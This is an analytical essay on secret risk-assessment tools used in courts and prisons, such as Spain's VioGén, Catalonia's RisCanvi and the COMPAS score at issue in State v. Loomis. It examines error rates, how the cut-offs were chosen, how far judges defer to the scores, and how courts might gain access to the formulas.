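A tool built by the government is harder to challenge than a psychiatrist hired by one side in a case. The judge knows who is paying the psychiatrist, and the other side can hire another. With a government tool, the executive writes the questions, sets the cut-offs and keeps the records of what people later did, so outsiders can hardly validate the tool or build a rival without the executive's help. Sometimes the executive is also a party to the case, as when a minister asks a court to keep a man locked up, or a prison defends its refusal to grant him leave. At other times the police only send the score to court along with a woman's complaint about her husband.

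A government tool is not necessarily worse than a company's, since a ministry has plenty of data and is not selling a product. But the ministry has an interest in protecting its budget and avoiding blame, and courts exist partly to check what the executive does to people.

### From a police form to a judge

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By early 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it, covering over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas* (2026) puts the number of active and supervised cases at 111,166.

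When a woman in Spain reports gender violence, the police ask her questions from a form, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether his threats have become worse in the past six months. The officer marks each item as present or absent, drawing on her answers, witnesses and police databases, and a formula turns the items into a risk band. Higher bands bring more protection, from occasional checks to a round-the-clock guard. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), the officer also sends the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges handling her case. Martínez, García and colleagues explain that judges can use both when deciding on protective orders or detention before trial.

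The judge therefore sees the answers and the band, but not how the answers produced the band. Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the system used a "simple algorithm" and declined to disclose the formula. Martínez and colleagues also describe the algorithm as classical statistics rather than artificial intelligence. A court could probably follow the calculation if the ministry published it, so the obstacle is secrecy.

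VioGén's band reflects the risk of any new act of gender violence, however minor, including psychological abuse and breaches of a court order. A judge who fears a killing therefore cannot take "low" as an estimate of that specific risk. In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation for lethal attacks, which can raise the band or alert the judge to a case "of special relevance". López Ossorio said that it came from four years of research on homicides, but he would not disclose how his team had built it.

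After that change, the number of extreme-risk cases rose and high-risk cases almost doubled. The ministry makes such revisions through instructions signed by its secretary of state for security. This revision is a natural test of how much the risk bands influence judges. If courts granted many more protective orders after March 2019 while the complaints stayed about the same, the new form would be the most likely reason.

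### The 95 per cent figure

Police officers keep the risk band that VioGén assigns in about 95 per cent of assessments. This figure covers police officers, not judges, though critics often quote it as evidence that humans have stopped deciding. AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study, which predates the current form.

The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because officers may raise a band but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, and her case then counts towards the 95 per cent. The figure does show that officers add protection in only about one case in twenty. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, concludes that the police are leaving the decision to the software. That is a fair description of police protection, because the band determines what the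 police do. A judge decides separately whether to grant an order, and can grant one whatever the band.

Most of the evidence about judges and VioGén comes from individual cases that ended in a death. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman's husband punched her in the face and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star reprinted. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately.

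In 2018 a woman in Castellón asked a court to forbid her husband from visiting their two daughters. AlgorithmWatch reports that the judge refused, partly because the police had assessed the risk as low, and seven months later the husband killed both girls.

Critics often cite Lobna Hemid's case alongside the others, but in hers the court departed from what the risk score suggested. VioGén rated her as low risk in January 2022, after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her husband ignored it and killed her within weeks. Her brother-in-law said her lawyer had told him that the police would do nothing because of the low score.

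Journalists investigated these cases because somebody died, so they cannot show how often judges follow a low score.

### Fifty-five deaths out of how many?

The best-known figure for VioGén's errors is reported in two versions. The New York Times examined Spanish judicial reports that gave the risk scores of 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed, and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 out of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, including those whose scores the newspaper never saw.

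The right figure is 55 of 98, or 56 per cent. The mistaken figure of 22 per cent makes VioGén look better and so weakens Sanz Gallardo's own criticism of it. Nobody outside the government can work out the figure for all 247, because the ministry declined to disclose their scores.

The bands may still be useful, even though 56 per cent of the women killed were in the lowest ones. At the time of the investigation, 83 per cent of active cases were in those bands. If the bands carried no information, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have been in the lowest ones, not 55. On these numbers, women in the higher bands were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women in the lower ones. The estimate is rough, because the 83 per cent comes from a single year and the deaths span more than a decade. Police protection may also have saved women in the higher bands, which would make VioGén look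 less accurate than it was.

The same caution applies to a dispute in Madrid. The regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid, said in a statement that VioGén had rated three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 as low risk. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that it also asked for an urgent review of the algorithms after finding that only 1 per cent of active cases were high or extreme risk. Four deaths are too few to judge a tool by, and a fairly good tool could easily produce the same result when most women are in the low band. The 1 per cent figure is more informative because it shows how high somebody has set the cut-off.

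For a judge, the rate of repeated violence is more useful than the number of killings. According to ministry figures in the same investigation, about 8 per cent of women rated "negligible" and 14 per cent of those rated "low" reported further harm. Across all cases, the ministry put the rate of repeat attacks at about 15 per cent. If these figures are comparable, a woman rated "low" faces nearly the average risk. A judge who knew that might grant an order she would otherwise have refused because of the "low" rating.

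#### Rationing patrols and granting orders

Since 2018 Eticas has repeatedly offered the ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén. Eticas says the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it. Eticas then worked with the Ana Bella Foundation to reverse-engineer the system from outside, and interviewed women who had used it. More than 80 per cent of them reported problems with the questionnaire, and only 35 per cent knew their score. Eticas also points out that people who helped develop VioGén conducted most of the studies of it.

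Eticas claims that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. If so, the top cut-off depends on the budget as well as on the danger, which would matter a great deal to a court. Eticas reached this conclusion without access to the formula, so it may be wrong, but the ministry could easily settle the question by publishing the cut-offs and the reasons for them.

Police can have a legitimate reason to ration protection. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day and that his force could not protect every victim. A patrol outside one woman's home cannot be outside another's, so the police need to rank cases. Protective orders are different because granting one does not leave fewer for others. A risk cut-off that makes sense for allocating patrols may therefore be much too high for deciding who gets an order, even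 if both decisions use the same risk estimate.

### The 2025 reform

The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024. A new police protocol followed in mid-2025, on 1 July according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The lowest of the five risk bands has gone, and the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) lists four: low, medium, high and extreme. Sanz Gallardo adds that officers must now collect more information about the context of the violence, and that victims receive personal protection plans.

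Without the bottom band, no judge can refuse an order on the ground that the police found no appreciable risk. But the reform may have made "low" less informative. If the ministry merged the two lowest bands, women with an 8 per cent chance of further harm now get the same label as women with a 14 per cent chance. Giving the percentage beside the band would show the difference.

A less visible change in the new protocol may help courts more. It alerts judges and prosecutors to cases that could turn into serious or lethal violence, and in those cases an automated note recommends that the court ask for a forensic assessment. That would give the judge an opinion from someone who has examined the people involved, which a police form cannot provide. But Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units that assess victims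 are overloaded or do not yet exist, although the prosecutor who coordinates work on violence against women considers VioGén-2 a good tool.

The questions are about to change again. The ministry is preparing new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026). Spain had a caretaker government in early December 2026, so the next government will have to launch them.

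### Facts that arrive already sorted

Sanz Gallardo accepts that VioGén does not replace the judge, but argues that it shapes the case before the judge sees it. The form determines which facts the police look for, and the risk band then affects how they interpret the rest of the woman's story, because people tend to rely too heavily on the first value they receive. The file that reaches court summarises a complicated situation in a closed category such as "low". A judge who cannot examine how the system produced that category has lost some control over the facts, even if she is entirely free to decide what to do about them.

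This claim differs from the premise that a tool answers the decisive question, and in one way it is harder to refute. A judge might reject every score and still never learn something the form did not cover.

A case from the Basque Country shows how a judge can depart from a tool's rating. The police there use their own tool, the EPV, now in a revised version called EPV-R. In 2018 it gave a low rating to the former husband of a woman known as María. He had not threatened to kill her, but he had stalked her and her daughter, walking around her house and ringing the entryphone. None of the tool's 20 items covered this behaviour. The judge noticed it in the police report and concluded that the risk was high.

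María's case supports only part of Sanz Gallardo's argument. The form left out the most important fact, but the judge saw it elsewhere in the file. Police reports also shaped what judges knew long before anyone attached a score to them. The danger is greatest when the court has little besides the form and little time to look further. Some Basque judges have to decide on protective measures within an hour.

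#### A published tool that the judge could not look up

The EPV's developers, a team of clinical psychologists, published far more about it than Spain's Interior Ministry has about VioGén. They started with 1,081 men whom women had reported to the Basque police. The police had classed 269 cases as severe violence and 812 as less severe. The psychologists chose the 20 items that best separated the two groups and then compared possible cut-offs.

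| Cut-off | Severe cases rated high | Less severe cases rated high |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 65% | 35% |
| 10 points | 48% | 19% |
| 12 points | 29% | 6% |

They chose 10 as a reasonable balance. At 10, the tool missed 140 of the 269 severe cases. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgement, and psychologists have no special authority to make it for a court.

The word "prediction" can mislead here, because the study did not follow the men to see which of them attacked again. The police had sorted them by the violence they had already committed, so a high score means that a man resembles those in the severe group. He may well be more dangerous for that reason.

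One Basque judge who regularly received the scores learned none of this, despite trying repeatedly to find out what they were based on. The revised tool can also fill in missing answers with average values, and the report the judge receives does not show when this has happened. Because the police send only the result, a judge may be unable to tell how a score was produced even when the tool has been published in a psychology journal.

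### What the Catalan audit found

RisCanvi, the tool that led a prosecutor to oppose three days' leave in Barcelona, covers five risks. Prison staff use a short screening version or a full version with 43 items. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, gives these error rates for the full version:

| Risk | Rated high, among those who did not do it | Not rated high, among those who did |
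|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 6% | 81% |
| Violent reoffending | 10% | 72% |
| Breaking the sentence, for example by escaping | 24% | 56% |
| Violence in prison | 21% | 44% |
| Self-harm | 12% | 51% |

RisCanvi ranks people by risk about as well as tools elsewhere do. A common measure is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The full version of RisCanvi reached 0.65 for any reoffending and 0.68 for violent reoffending. In 2017, López Ossorio's own team reported results between 0.658 and 0.8 for VioGén.

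The error rates in the second column are less alarming than they look because the audit counts only "high" as a positive. A prisoner rated medium who later reoffends is therefore a miss. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, describes such misses as predictions of no risk, which is wrong for everyone rated medium. The difference matters in court because the Barcelona prosecutor relied on a medium rating. The audit doesn't show how often the tool errs when prosecutors treat medium as a warning too.

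A high rating can also mean very little when the event is rare. According to the audit, about 0.5 per cent of prisoners break their sentence, or 50 in every 10,000. The full version would rate 22 of those 50 as high risk, along with about 2,360 prisoners who would not break their sentence. A prisoner rated high risk would therefore have less than a one in a hundred chance of doing so. If judges refused leave because of this rating alone, they would refuse more than a hundred prisoners for each one who would have broken his sentence.

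Dribia found that the cut-offs keep false alarms low but lead to many misses. It advised against choosing them by calculation alone, because the choice requires knowing how staff use the tool and with what consequences. The audit found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The screening version underestimated the risk of self-harm among foreigners, women and people under 30, and made more errors about reoffending by foreigners. These findings are milder than later accounts suggest. Martínez Cristóbal, for example, writes of worrying discriminatory biases against all three groups.

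RisCanvi's code had no documentation, so any query or change depended on one consultant who worked for an outside supplier. The prison service could withhold the formula from a court, but without that consultant it might have struggled to explain the formula even if it wanted to.

### Three judges and a score

In 2022 the criminal law researcher Alemán Aróstegui interviewed people who use RisCanvi or receive its results. *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (2023) draws on 20 interviews, including ten with staff from two prisons, three with defence lawyers, three with judges and one with a pair of prosecutors. Alemán Aróstegui does not claim that the interviews are representative.

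Teams are supposed to rate the 43 items together, but staff said that one person usually does it alone for lack of time. Many found items such as "antisocial values" ambiguous, and two said that colleagues sometimes worded the evidence to push a rating up or down. A court that received only the final band would not know any of this. The report to the judge might give the five results as just a row of letters, such as "M-M-A-B-A" (the Spanish initials for medium, high and low). One psychologist said that staff added no explanation because they did not know how the algorithm weighted the items.

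All three judges said that nobody had given them information about RisCanvi and that they had looked it up themselves. They considered the score important but not decisive, and thought it needed support from the rest of the report. They would grant leave to a prisoner with a medium or high rating if the prison explained how it would manage the risk. One said that relying on the score alone would leave a decision without proper reasons. But another said that the court was going "a bit blind" when staff recommended leave despite a high rating, and that a high rating was hard to ignore.

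The prosecutors were much better informed. Their office had sat on the commission that led to the tool's creation, and they had received a full presentation when it came into use. They usually opposed leave when a rating was high. The defence had no such advantage. One lawyer had asked several times how staff had reached a result, and was refused each time on the ground that the report already contained everything.

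The judges' lack of information could lead them into error even when they reasoned well. Prison staff are allowed to correct a rating they disagree with, but only one of the three judges knew this. He inferred that if a team recommended leave but left a high rating in place, the rating probably meant something. That would be sensible if teams corrected ratings they thought wrong, but most staff said they rarely or never did. Some did not think the score important enough, while others saw no reason to change a result if they had filled in the form properly. Alemán Aróstegui adds that lowering a rating could expose staff to blame if the prisoner reoffended.

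Martínez Cristóbal concludes more harshly that judges defer to RisCanvi almost absolutely and merely validate its results. He cites a 2023 work by Alemán Aróstegui for this, but the judges in her interview study of that year said nearly the opposite. His article relies on documents and earlier research and gives no figures on how judges decided. He thinks judges defer because they fear blame. That pressure is plausible, and one of the interviewed judges mentioned media exposure himself, but this is far from enough to show that judges almost always defer.

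The interviews are also weak evidence for the opposite view. Judges have an obvious reason to describe themselves as independent, and the interviews included only three. Some prison staff said that judges used high ratings to refuse leave without considering the rest of the report. The lawyers thought that judges, influenced by prosecutors, gave the score more weight than the prison teams did. Most likely, a high rating makes leave harder to obtain without ruling it out. To find out how much harder, researchers would have to compare decisions about similar prisoners with different ratings, because judges cannot reliably report their own automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily).

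### When the minister is the applicant

In the Catalan cases, the prison service supplies the score and the prosecutor argues from it. In Australia, the government itself can ask a court to keep a convicted terrorist in prison after his sentence ends. The court must be satisfied to a high degree of probability that he would pose an unacceptable risk of committing a serious terrorism offence. Abdul Nacer Benbrika had served 15 years for terrorism offences in Melbourne when the Supreme Court of Victoria ordered up to three more years in prison in December 2020.

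The experts' assessments drew on VERA-2R, a guide for judging how dangerous a violent extremist is. The assessor rates a list of factors, such as the person's beliefs and intentions, and then forms an overall opinion without using a secret formula. The Australian government had not built VERA-2R, but it had a study that was critical of the tool and had not disclosed that study to Benbrika's lawyers.

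Openness about the method was therefore not enough. The lawyers could read the list of factors and cross-examine the experts about each one, but they could not ask about research they had never heard of. The judge did not know about the study either. He might have understood it, since it takes no technical skill to grasp a finding that a tool predicts poorly, but the applicant controlled whether he would see it.

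A government that seeks someone's detention using a tool it built poses a more serious problem than an unhelpful ministry in a case between other people. It has an interest in the tool's reputation, and if it has also commissioned or collected research on the tool, it knows the weaknesses better than anyone. A court can ask whether such research exists without understanding the tool's code.

### Who should control the technology?

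The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, addressed executive control of court technology in its Opinion No. 26 (2023). Sanz Gallardo reads the opinion as saying that judicial independence includes the capacity to understand, audit and question the information that goes into a judge's reasoning. By that standard, a judge can lose some independence even if no one tells her what to decide. The Catalan judges, who had to look up RisCanvi for themselves, lacked the capacity it requires.

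The opinion is advisory, and control of court technology covers only part of the problem. If a ministry runs the courts' own computers, judges can ask to run them instead. But VioGén belongs to the police and RisCanvi to the prisons, and both would keep producing scores even if every court managed its own systems. Judges would also gain little from taking over these tools, since the police would still have to decide where to send patrols, and prisons would still have to decide whom to treat. A court only needs the executive to hand over the error rates, the reasons for the cut-offs and any study that found fault with the tool.

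## When a company builds the tool

An agency that licenses a tool from a company may be unable to explain to a court how the cut-offs were chosen, whereas a ministry that designs its own can do so if it wants to. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) reports that when New York's parole board refused to release a prisoner in 2016 because of a high score, it did not know how the software had calculated the score. The software was COMPAS, owned by equivant, which was then called Northpointe. The company treats the formula as a trade secret, a kind of property that lasts as long as the owner keeps the information secret.

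### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting, alleging that he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

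The presentence report included a COMPAS bar chart that rated Loomis from 1 to 10 on his risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending. He scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years under supervision. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years.

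Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request, saying he would have passed exactly the same sentence if the report had never mentioned COMPAS.

On appeal, Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said he could not check that the information used to sentence him was accurate, because the formula was secret. He also argued that the score described a group of people, although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

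The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) wrote for the majority that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report and argue that the score was wrong. She thought a score could make a sentence more individual by giving the judge more information, provided it was not the deciding factor. She also held that using sex made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on sex when sentencing him.

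Wisconsin judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, because she worried that readers would miss the distinction. The company's own summary, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, said that the state could keep using COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions".

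The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* finds a "troubling paradox" in the ruling: if a judge may use a secret score only when she would pass the same sentence without it, it is hard to see why she should have it. One answer is that the score can confirm her view, and the sentencing judge did say that COMPAS had reinforced his. But confirmation is worth something only if the score could also have contradicted him, and he said only what he would have done with no score, not with a low one. If a low score would have led him to consider probation, the score mattered more than the ruling allows, and if it would have changed nothing, the score served no purpose.

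### Does equal ignorance make a hearing fair?

Loomis relied on *Gardner v Florida* (1977), in which a judge sentenced Gardner to death partly on the basis of a report he had not fully disclosed to the lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was unfair because Gardner had no chance to deny or explain the information. Bradley thought Loomis's case was different because Loomis and the judge "had access to the same copy of the risk assessment".

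That does not fully answer Loomis, who complained that nobody in the courtroom could tell whether the score was right. It would be a complete answer if his complaint had been that the judge knew something he did not. Suppose a judge receives an anonymous letter calling the defendant dangerous and immediately shows it to him. They now know the same amount. The defendant can say that the letter is wrong, but he cannot explain why, because he does not know who wrote it or on what grounds. The judge has no way to decide whether to believe him or the letter. Sharing the letter was fair to him but did not make it more reliable. Gardner's judge was better placed than Loomis's in one respect, because he could read the undisclosed passages and form a view of them.

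Nishi extends this reasoning in *Privatizing Sentencing* (2019). If the company had disclosed its source code and neither the judge nor the defendant could read it, they would still have been equally informed. A rule that requires only equal access is therefore satisfied even if neither of them understands the code.

Validation would have been a better reason for allowing the score, because a court can judge a tool by its results without seeing the formula. Bradley cited some studies. New York had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 Californian study found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study, so the court was relying on mixed results from other states.

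The judges who decided the appeal were not much better informed. Justice Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, and the court had refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called this a mistake and wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get".

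### Five written cautions

The court did not leave judges entirely without help. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now tell them that:

- the company has used its property rights to keep the weights and the method of scoring secret;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
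- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- the company developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that these cautions will achieve little. It argues that they do not explain how serious the criticisms are, so even a sceptical judge would not know how far to discount the score. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about race, for example, does not learn how wide a gap ProPublica found between black and white defendants. Both points follow from the wording of the cautions, and I think they are right. The comment also argues that official enthusiasm for risk tools, and people's tendency to stay close to the first number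 they see, will outweigh a paragraph of warnings. This is a prediction about behaviour, which experiments can test. The comment would have preferred the court to exclude secret tools, or to restrict them until more studies existed.

There is still a good defence of the ruling. The state's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), argued that the judge had exercised his discretion properly, and Loomis's own lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. A ban would have returned judges to relying on intuition, which the Wisconsin court had warned them about in an earlier case, and deprived low-risk offenders of evidence that could keep them out of prison.

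The benefit of using risk scores could be large. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* used machine learning to predict arrests among people released on parole from New York prisons between 2012 and 2015. It estimated that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without more arrests if it had chosen people by predicted risk. But the study used its own model and did not need Northpointe's formula. Its finding supports using risk scores but does not justify keeping them secret.

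The defence also assumes that judges will follow the limits. In another Wisconsin case, which Nishi recounts, Paul Zilly had agreed with prosecutors on a year in jail for theft. The judge saw his COMPAS score, called it "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in prison. The judge later reduced the sentence and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given a year and a half, six months less than he did. *Loomis* forbids using a score in this way, but a less candid judge could appear to comply by citing the seriousness of the theft and Zilly's record, and an appeal court would find it hard to catch her.

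### What the company decides

Like the makers of HART in Durham, a commercial developer has to decide what counts as reoffending, and over how many years. Suppose police arrest a man for shoplifting nine years after his release. He is a success if the developer counts convictions within two years, but if it counts any arrest within ten, he is a reoffender and the model is trained to rate people like him as risky. Nishi points out that developers often make such choices with no instructions from the legislature, and that the judge who receives the score usually cannot see what they chose.

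The company also chooses whom to compare the defendant with. Northpointe uses records of offenders from several places, which it calls norm group data, to turn a raw result into the number that a parole board sees. The same man would look less dangerous if compared with people who had worse records. In *Loomis* the two sides disagreed about how the comparison worked. The state said that COMPAS asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Loomis believed that the formula treated being male as a risk factor.

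The difference could have changed his score in either direction. Suppose a raw result of 30 is higher than 75 per cent of men's results and 92 per cent of women's. A tool that sorts people into ten equal groups would put anyone with a 30 in group 9 if it compared them with a population of half men and half women. If it compared people only with others of their own sex, a man with a 30 would fall to group 8 and a woman would rise to group 10. So on the state's account, being a man may have lowered Loomis's score, while on his own account, being a man raised it.

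Bradley approved the use of sex without deciding which account was true. She reasoned that it made the tool more accurate, since ignoring sex would produce inaccurate scores for both men and women. That is a sensible reason for raising men's scores, because men reoffend more often on average, but a poor one for comparing people only with their own sex, which in the example makes the woman look more dangerous than a man who gave the same answers. The court may therefore have approved same-sex comparison for a reason that instead supports raising men's scores, and it could not find out because the formula was secret.

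Then the company has to decide which scores count as "high". Nishi suspects that commercial interest pushes developers towards caution. The newspapers may name the tool if someone with a low score commits a murder, but nobody will ever know if someone with a high score who stays in prison would have done no harm. A vendor therefore has a reason to prefer false positives, though Nishi gives no evidence that Northpointe acted on it. Elected judges and interior ministers have the same reason, but they have to answer for their choice in public.

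The label "violent recidivism" can also mislead people about what the tool measures. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never been violent. A judge who sees a high score under that label could easily assume that the offender has been violent before.

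### Question 19

The court in *Loomis* assumed that a person can protect himself by checking the answers on his form. Glenn Rodríguez checked his. He had been in prison in New York for 26 years, since the age of 16, for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had gone ten years without breaking a prison rule. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, and one of its main concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

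In Question 19 on the form, the assessor gives an opinion on whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's assessor ticked yes. The form records the official disciplinary history separately.

To learn whether this mattered, Rodríguez compared his form with those of other prisoners. Washington Monthly reports that he found a man whose answers were the same as his except for question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 after a new assessment changed his answer to that question from yes to no. These comparisons gave Rodríguez good reason to believe that one tick had caused his high score, but they did not prove it. The second prisoner's other answers may have been different from his, so his own score might have fallen by less. He also relied on friends who were willing to show him their forms, which few prisoners could count on.

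The story comes from Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, who told it twice. In the second version, The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Rodríguez could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. In the first, more detailed version, the prison employee responsible for his assessment agreed in writing in September 2016 that the answer should be changed, but nobody changed it. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and this time the commissioners granted him parole. He left prison in May.

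The company's secrecy made the error much harder to prove, but publishing the formula would not have corrected it. A state employee had ticked the wrong box, and the state left the mistake in place after the prison admitted it.

The board's second decision also complicates the claim that COMPAS decides who gets parole. Martha Rayner, a law professor, wrote in a newspaper article that the board should not be able to "outsource parole decisions" to the algorithm (Fordham Law News, *Times Union*, 2023). Yet in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) found cases in which the commissioners refused parole despite low scores. In 90 per cent of the interviews they sampled, the original crime was at least part of the reason for refusal. The board seems to have treated a high score as a reason to refuse parole, but it did not always grant parole when the score was low,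 so it kept its power to decide.

### Is sentencing partly private?

Nishi argues that private developers now play a large part in sentencing, though no one decided that they should. Judges cannot see the choices built into a tool, and they tend to trust the result because it looks scientific, so those choices influence the sentence. The American Constitution restricts governments but mostly does not restrict private companies. A defendant could therefore challenge a sentencing commission's decision to count arrests as reoffending, but he may not find out about the same decision when a vendor makes it.

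To fill this gap, Nishi turns to the private delegation doctrine, which limits how far American legislatures may hand public power to private bodies. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners impose labour agreements on all the others in their area. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which local boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

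Nishi draws two requirements from these and later cases. A public body must actually supervise the private one, using standards the legislature has set, and the private body must not be able to use public power for its own profit.

COMPAS resembles the scheme the Court upheld in that the company proposes a score and the judge may reject it. Nishi would distinguish the two because the coal commission could understand and change a proposed price, whereas a judge cannot change a definition of reoffending she has never seen. The legislature often gives no guidance either. Nishi contrasts the detailed goals Congress set for the federal sentencing commission in *Mistretta* with state laws that provide little more than an instruction to use a risk tool. In Wisconsin, the corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012.

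COMPAS does better on conflicts of interest. A company that wants to sell its tool has good reason to make it accurate, as Nishi accepts. But it also has reason to withhold details that might make the tool look weaker than a competitor's.

The doctrine is a weak basis for a lawsuit. When Nishi wrote, the Supreme Court had not used it to strike down a law since 1936, although state courts and lower federal courts still applied it. She concedes that a challenge to risk tools would probably fail. She recommends the doctrine to legislators instead, as a guide to writing better laws. For instance, legislators could have a public commission define reoffending and choose the data.

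A deeper objection is that the doctrine concerns formal powers, and Northpointe has none, because a COMPAS score, unlike the coal agreements, does not legally bind anyone. A case in Nishi's footnotes suggests a reply. New York's labour department had discretion in setting certain wage rates, but in practice it took them from agreements that unions and employers had negotiated privately. By Nishi's account, a federal appeals court held in 1991 that this was an unconstitutional delegation because the department did not exercise its discretion.

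That comes closer to an indirect transfer than anything in *Loomis*, and it suggests that a defendant would have to prove that judges in practice adopt the company's scores. But the Wisconsin court found that Loomis's judge had given his score "little or no weight". Wage rates and coal prices are general rules, so the doctrine fits the company's choice of a cut-off, which applies to everyone, better than it fits the six-year sentence a judge imposed on one man.

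### Which is easier to hold to account?

Unlike a government, a company cannot be voted out or held to the Constitution, but it can lose its contract, and the agency that hired it remains responsible. That responsibility means little if the agency does not understand what it bought. But an agency can choose among vendors, while Spanish courts have no alternative to VioGén, and some vendors of criminal justice software disclose far more than Northpointe does. The vendor of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA, gives defendants access to the source code under a court's protective order. This evidently did not ruin its business, since it claimed more than half of the American market in 2017.

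Neither companies nor public agencies disclose their tools willingly. Spain's Interior Ministry has kept VioGén's formula secret even though it has no product to sell. New York City's medical examiner went further and claimed trade secret protection for DNA software it had written itself with public money. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to show the code to one defendant, and according to Washington Monthly, his experts soon found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors. The medical examiner's laboratory had no competitors, so commercial harm was a weak reason for secrecy, but it did have an interest in protecting convictions that relied on the software.

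Courts may find it easier to force a vendor to share its secrets, because they have long experience of making companies do so in civil cases. *Flores v Stanford* was a civil case brought by prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they had committed when young. They said that New York's parole board relied on COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had been convicted at 13. At 26 he had a high score for violence and had been refused parole three times.

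In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to produce the norm group data and the regression models behind its two scales of reoffending. Only named lawyers and approved experts could see them. Northpointe then tried to keep them from the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She had said publicly that the company should be put out of business, and that open models predict just as well. Northpointe said that letting her see the material would threaten its existence. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this argument in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). Rudin had never worked for a competitor, she had agreed to keep the material confidential, and the prisoners needed her to examine it.

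Northpointe also pointed out that all but one of the named prisoners had favourable scores when the board refused them parole. This was a fair objection to their case, and it again suggests that the board was not simply obeying the software. But the order shows that a court can gain access to the formula without making it public. The Wisconsin court had taken COMPAS's secrecy as given, and did not discuss whether a protective order could have let Loomis's expert examine the tool.

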